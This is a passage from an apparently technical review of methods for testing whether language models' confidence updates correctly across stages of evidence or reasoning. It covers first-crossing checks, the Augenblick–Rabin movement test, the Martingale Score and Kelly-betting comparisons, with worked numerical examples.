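*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) applies the requirement to reports that only pass on existing evidence. Such reports should not change a model's score, or how much the score changes when new evidence arrives. Recent models can do well on related tests. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), where the exact probabilities are known, Opus and Sol responded to new reports almost exactly as much as they should have. Their responses to a verbatim copy of an existing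 report and to a paraphrase of it differed by at most 0.0006.

Checking that confidence stays stable is not enough, because the answer can still change. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), repeated assertions led vision-language models to give up correct answers, but no model's mean stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any condition. A user could not have told from the confidence that the answer had become less reliable.

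A signal can also be stable because it never responds to anything. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured how much confidence differed between paraphrased questions. The absolute difference was only 0.025 for stated confidence, which was nearly always close to 1, and 0.163 for a form of self-consistency. Part of the 0.163 is sampling noise, because two sets of 16 samples from the same prompt would differ by about 0.14 on average if half the samples agreed with the answer. A study therefore needs to repeat identical prompts and report how much confidence varies across the repeats.

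Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, reports both stability and responsiveness. For two small GPT models, probability estimates stayed within a preset margin for 94% and 100% of paraphrases, but in only 71% and 81% of cases when the evidence came before the definitions instead of after. Contradictory evidence moved the estimates in the right direction in 96% and 100% of cases.

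To see why a calibration error and an invariance test should be used together, suppose a clue raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, and filler leaves it at 0.2.

| System | Confidence before / after clue / after filler | ECE at each stage with real clues | Change after filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Counts turns | 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
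| Follows the evidence | 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Next to each ECE@T, a study could report the mean absolute change in confidence when filler replaces the clue, with the answer held fixed so that a new guess does not affect the comparison. It should also give the signed change, the accuracy in each condition and the variation between identical prompts. The placebo test did not measure whether filler also weakens the response to the next useful turn. Adding a condition in which the real clue follows the filler would show this.

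## Testing the whole path of confidence and the moment of stopping

A system that can request more evidence usually answers as soon as its confidence reaches a threshold, so the stage at which it answers depends on the confidences themselves. The system can therefore be perfectly calibrated at every fixed stage and still be overconfident when it answers.

### Stopping at the first high value

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets half of them right, and rates its confidence in each answer at two stages without changing the answer. At each stage, it gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.8, and 40 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.2, and 10 of them are right. ECE is 0 at both stages. Suppose also that the same 40 right answers get 0.8 both times, but the 10 wrong answers that get 0.8 are different each time.

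| Confidence at stage one, then two | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |

A system that accepts each answer when its confidence first reaches 0.8 accepts 50 answers at stage one and ten more at stage two, and all ten of the later answers are wrong. Of the 60 accepted answers, 67% are right, although the system's confidence in each was 0.8.

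Each extra stage gives wrong answers another chance to receive high confidence by mistake. If there were five such stages and each overrated a different ten wrong answers, the system would accept all 50 wrong answers along with the same 40 right ones, and only 44% of the accepted answers would be right. Accuracy can also be higher than the stated confidence. If the same ten wrong answers got 0.8 at both stages, and every right answer got 0.8 at least once, 83% of the accepted answers would be right. Each stage can be calibrated in all of these cases.

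Sequential calibration rules them out because it requires confidence at stage two to reflect the information the system had at stage one. If the two reported confidences were the system's only information, its stage-two confidences would have to be those in the table's last column. The system would then accept no further answers at stage two, and 80% of the 50 it had already accepted would be right.

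The general argument is short. Let $c_t$ be the confidence at stage $t$, $z_t$ the correctness of the answer given there, and $\tau$ the stage at which the system stops. Whether it stops at stage $t$ depends only on what it knows by then. Under sequential calibration, the answers it accepts at stage $t$ therefore have a mean confidence equal to their chance of being right. Adding up the stages gives

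$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c_\tau - z_\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{system stops}\}\bigr] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\bigl[(c_t - z_t)\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau = t\}\bigr] = 0.$$

When a stopping rule depends only on confidence, it is enough for each confidence to be calibrated given the system's earlier confidences, which is a weaker condition.

### Checking first crossings

This equation gives a direct test. The researcher picks a threshold, finds the first stage in each case where confidence reaches it, and compares mean confidence with accuracy at those stages only.

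Pipping-Gamón and Wyner ran the test on ESPN's forecasts. They used the first moment at which a team's published chance of winning reached a threshold while time remained in the game.

| League and threshold | Losses implied by the forecasts | Actual losses | Gap (95% interval), points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, 0.90 | 8.8% | 12.5% | 3.7 (2.7 to 4.7) |
| Basketball, 0.95 | 4.2% | 6.5% | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
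| Football, 0.90 | 7.6% | 8.5% | 0.9 (−0.9 to 2.8) |
| Football, 0.95 | 3.3% | 4.6% | 1.3 (−0.2 to 2.9) |

The basketball forecasts had looked almost perfectly calibrated at fixed times, but teams lost about 50% more often than the forecasts implied once their forecast chance of winning first reached 95%.

Random error in the forecasts could produce this pattern. Forecasts that are sometimes a little too high and sometimes a little too low may be right on average at any fixed time, but a forecast is more likely to first cross a threshold when its error is upward. The typical basketball game has 466 published updates, so there are many chances for an upward error to push the forecast over the threshold.

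The same risk arises when a program checks a language model's current answer and confidence after each reasoning step and stops the reasoning once the confidence is high enough. Here the stages add reasoning instead of outside evidence. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tried thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 with a 7-billion-parameter model, and even the strictest gave high failure rates on olympiad problems. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) found that confidence tends to rise as reasoning continues, even when the reasoning leads to a wrong answer, so high confidence late in the process is poor evidence that the answer is right.

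One remedy is to choose the threshold by the errors that stopping causes. In *Conformal Thinking* (2026), the user specifies a tolerable error rate, such as how often early-stopped answers are wrong, and the method sets the threshold to stay within it. The confidence does not have to be calibrated for this, but it still has to separate right answers from wrong ones. In the two-stage example, no threshold gives 80% accuracy. A threshold of 0.8 gives 67%, and one of 0.2 accepts everything at stage one and gives 50%.

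First-crossing results for the guessing games and quizbowl sets would be easy to compute from recorded confidences, but nobody seems to have published them. Li and colleagues had models answer only from their most confident states, but they ranked the states separately instead of finding the first point in each problem where confidence was high.

### The highest confidence on the losing side

When a team loses after holding a big lead, commentators often quote its highest chance of winning during the game. On November 5, 2019, ESPN gave the Chicago Bulls a 96.9% chance of winning while they led the Los Angeles Lakers by 18 points, but they lost. Counting games shows where the 11% that Pipping-Gamón and Wyner calculated for a peak of 0.9 comes from.

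Suppose Teams A and B play 180 evenly matched games, with sequentially calibrated forecasts that move without jumps. Team A wins 90 of them, and in each its forecast must pass 0.9 on the way to 1. A team whose forecast is exactly 0.9 wins nine times out of ten, so Team A must have reached 0.9 in 100 games and lost ten of them. The same is true of Team B, so the eventual loser reached 0.9 in 20 of the 180 games, or 11%.

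In general, a team that starts with probability $p$ reaches $x$ with probability $p/x$, and a share $1-x$ of those that reach it lose. For the two teams together,

$$P(\text{loser reached } x) = \frac{p}{x}(1-x) + \frac{1-p}{x}(1-x) = \frac{1}{x} - 1.$$

The result does not depend on the starting probability, provided neither team starts above $x$. It is 5.3% for a peak of 0.95 and 1.0% for 0.99. These values are slightly more than $1-x$ because both teams can reach $x$ in the same game.

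Real forecasts jump. A team whose forecast goes straight from 0.85 to 0.97 is less likely to lose than one whose forecast stops at exactly 0.9, so jumps make collapses rarer, and $1/x - 1$ becomes an upper limit on how often they should happen. Too many collapses are therefore evidence against sequential calibration, but a low number is inconclusive.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner combine games with different favourites by converting each loser's peak into a percentile among calibrated games with the same starting odds. At most 5% of games should score above the 95th percentile. In basketball, 6.3% of 8,276 games did, an excess of 1.3 points with an interval from 0.4 to 2.3. In football, 4.5% of 1,848 games did, and the test on the whole distribution found no departure ($p = 0.736$). But the football interval runs from −2.0 to 1.1 points, so an excess nearly as large as basketball's is still possible.

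Feed errors don't account for the basketball result. In 16 games, the feed at some point gave the eventual loser a win probability of 1, but excluding those games changed the test statistic only from 0.097 to 0.096.

The method works for any yes-or-no claim that stays the same, such as "this answer is right". The losing side is whichever of "right" and "wrong" turns out to be false. In the two-stage example, 20 wrong answers reached a confidence of 0.8, and the system gave ten right answers a 0.8 chance of being wrong. The losing side therefore reached 0.8 for 30 of the 100 answers, above the limit of 25%. The test will often be weak for short dialogues, because confidence can jump a long way in a single turn.

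### Movement and uncertainty

Someone whose confidence swings back and forth should be learning something as it moves. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns this intuition into a test that does not require knowing who was right.

Let $q_t$ be the confidence in a fixed claim at stage $t$. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in $q_t$. Uncertainty is $q_t(1-q_t)$, which is largest when $q_t$ is one half and 0 when $q_t$ is 0 or 1. If confidence updates correctly, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

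Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the claim that two coin tosses will both land heads. Confidence starts at 1/4, so initial uncertainty is 3/16.

| Tosses | Confidence | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 5/16 |
| Tails, then either (two cases) | 1/4, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The average movement across the four equally likely cases is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses remove. The two quantities can differ in any single case.

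The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step,

$$(q_{t+1}-q_t)^2 - \bigl[q_t(1-q_t) - q_{t+1}(1-q_{t+1})\bigr] = (2q_t-1)(q_t-q_{t+1}).$$

By the martingale property, the expected change from any starting value is 0, so the right-hand side averages 0. It is positive on average when confidence tends to drift back towards one half, which would mean earlier values were too extreme.

The test detects the problem in the two-stage example without using any outcomes. Confidence changes by 0.6 on 20 of the 100 answers, so average movement is 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072. Uncertainty is 0.16 at both stages, so there is no reduction to match the movement.

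A single case can be enough to show incorrect updating if the swings are large. Augenblick and Rabin proved that, for a claim that starts at one half, correct updating produces total movement above about 2.07 with a probability of at most 5%. Six swings between 0.2 and 0.8 would exceed this threshold. With many small movements, the usual normal approximation can fail, and they recommend using the average test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3.

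The 2019 version of the paper applies the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast geopolitical events. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Volunteers whose probabilities moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to show excess movement in the second half. An algorithm's probabilities for baseball games moved 7% too little, and prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much.

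The test cannot detect predictable changes from a confidence of one half, because $2q_t - 1$ is 0 there. A forecaster who always moved from 1/2 to 3/4 would pass, although the rise was predictable. A system that never changes its confidence would also pass, however wrong it was. If outcomes are available, the researcher can add them as a final stage, where confidence becomes 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A constant 0.9 on answers that are right half the time would then fail, with a movement of 0.41 and a reduction of 0.09. A constant 0.5 would still pass, even if 90% of the answers were right.

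### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* tests the same property by regression. The researcher records a confidence $b$ in each of many claims before and after some reasoning and fits the line

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \text{error}.$$

The score is the slope $\beta_1$, which is 0 when updating is correct. A positive slope means that confidence rises more for claims that already had high confidence, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. A negative slope suggests overreaction, because high values tend to come back down.

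In the two-stage example, answers that start at 0.8 fall by 0.12 on average and answers that start at 0.2 rise by 0.12, so the score, which is the slope, is −0.24/0.6 = −0.4. When the starting confidences average one half, the excess movement in the movement test equals −2 times the score times the variance of those confidences, here −2 × (−0.4) × 0.09 = 0.072.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions posted to the ChangeMyView forum, and decisions to accept or reject conference papers. GPT-4o read each reasoning step and rated the confidence it expressed. When the models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the forum opinions. At 0.103, a claim that starts 0.5 higher gains about 0.05 more per step, which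 can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference.

A positive slope shows that confidence changed predictably, but not whether the initial or final value was wrong. Suppose a model starts with confidences of 0.6 and 0.4 when the right values are 0.8 and 0.2, and reasoning then moves it to those values. The slope is positive even though reasoning made the confidences more accurate. On the forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores, which makes it less likely that reasoning was correcting the initial values there.

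The slope also misses a steady drift. A program that added 0.1 to every confidence would have a score of 0, because the rise doesn't depend on where confidence started. The intercept $\beta_0$ would be 0.1, so a study should report it as well.

Noise is a bigger problem for both tests. If a reading is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, and the fall looks like overreaction. For a perfect updater whose confidences have variance $V$, measured with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected slope is

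$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{V+\sigma^2}.$$

The same noise adds $2\sigma^2$ to excess movement at every step. When half of 20 samples agree with the answer, the self-consistency estimate has a noise variance of 0.0125. This adds 0.025 of false movement per step, a tenth of the largest possible uncertainty.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* corrects for this. Its version of the score replaces the current reading with the previous one, whose noise has no connection with the latest change:

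$$\frac{\text{Cov}(b_{t+1}-b_t,\; b_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(b_t,\; b_{t-1})}.$$

This needs at least three readings per claim. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings, the ordinary score was −0.035 and the corrected score was 0.002.

The study then applied the corrected tests to five language models that chose laboratory experiments and received the results. All five overreacted to new data, most strongly at the first step. *Martingale Score* found entrenchment instead, but its models mostly worked through their own reasoning, while these received fresh measurements. Independent noise can't explain the earlier result, since it pushes the slope down and the slopes were positive.

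### Betting one forecast against another

In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, Beuoy (2026) compares forecasters by having them bet against each other as their forecasts change. Each forecaster sizes its bets by the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, at odds that balance the bets. A forecaster's score is the money it holds.

In Beuoy's example, Bob and Alice forecast a basketball game at the start of each quarter. Bob gives the home team 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice gives it 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. The home team wins, and their average Brier scores are equal, at 0.145. But if they bet against each other, starting with \$50 each, Alice ends with about \$59 and Bob with \$41. Bob bets on the home team just before both forecasts are at 50%, while Alice bets on it just before both are at 80%. The split would have been the same if the home team had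 lost, because all bets are effectively settled once the two agree.

In simulated games, betting picked the correct model over one that swung too much in response to recent points in 96% of games, compared with 80% for the average Brier score. When the wrong model only misjudged a team's strength, betting could do worse than the Brier score, at 76% against 81%. Betting scores each system relative to the other, so two badly calibrated systems could split the money evenly. It would suit a comparison of two confidence signals on the same transcripts.

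### When the answer changes between stages

The tests differ in what data they need and in whether they allow the model to change its answer.

| Test | Needs outcomes | Needs a fixed claim |
|---|---|---|
| First crossing | Yes | No |
| Losing side's peak | Yes | Yes |
| Movement and uncertainty | No | Yes |
| Martingale Score | No | Yes |
| Kelly betting | Only if the forecasts still differ at the end | Yes |

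The first-crossing check allows a model to change its answer because it tests only whether the accepted answer is correct. If a model names Chiang Mai with confidence 0.4 and then Bogor with 0.85, a threshold of 0.8 selects Bogor, and the check tests whether Bogor is right. The stopping rules in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) also use a running answer that can change from step to step.

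The other tests can give badly wrong results if they use confidence in the current answer, which may change, instead of confidence in a fixed claim. The doctor in the earlier blood-test example updates perfectly. Confidence in disease A starts at 0.80, then falls to 0.31 in 26% of cases and rises to 0.97 in the rest. Movement and uncertainty reduction for that fixed claim are both 0.085. But when A becomes unlikely, the doctor switches to B with confidence 0.69, so confidence in the current diagnosis falls only from 0.80 to 0.69. Average movement drops to 0.025 while uncertainty reduction stays at 0.085, which makes the doctor seem to update far too little.

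The Martingale Score would suggest the opposite. Confidence in the current diagnosis rises by 0.10 on average for these patients, but it would not change for patients whose diagnosis was already certain. If the data included both groups, the slope would be −0.10/0.20 = −0.5, which would suggest strong overreaction even though the doctor has made no mistake.

The researcher has to track confidence in a claim that could have been chosen without knowing the outcome. The reference answer doesn't qualify, because confidence in the true answer should rise on average. The easiest choice is the model's first guess. If that guess is Chiang Mai, the researcher asks after every clue how likely it is that the city is Chiang Mai, even once the model has switched to Bogor.

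With a closed list of cities, the model could instead give a probability for each city at every stage. Augenblick and Rabin proved that total movement across all the candidates should equal the total reduction in uncertainty, so the test allows the favourite to change. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) similarly applies the martingale condition to a model's whole distribution over answers as the model reads its own earlier outputs.

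Confidence that the evidence is sufficient refers to a larger body of evidence at each stage, so it isn't confidence in a fixed claim and should usually rise. 20Q and GUESS include only successful games, and selecting games by their outcome can make even correct updates look predictable. To run these tests on guessing games, a researcher would also need the games that were discarded.
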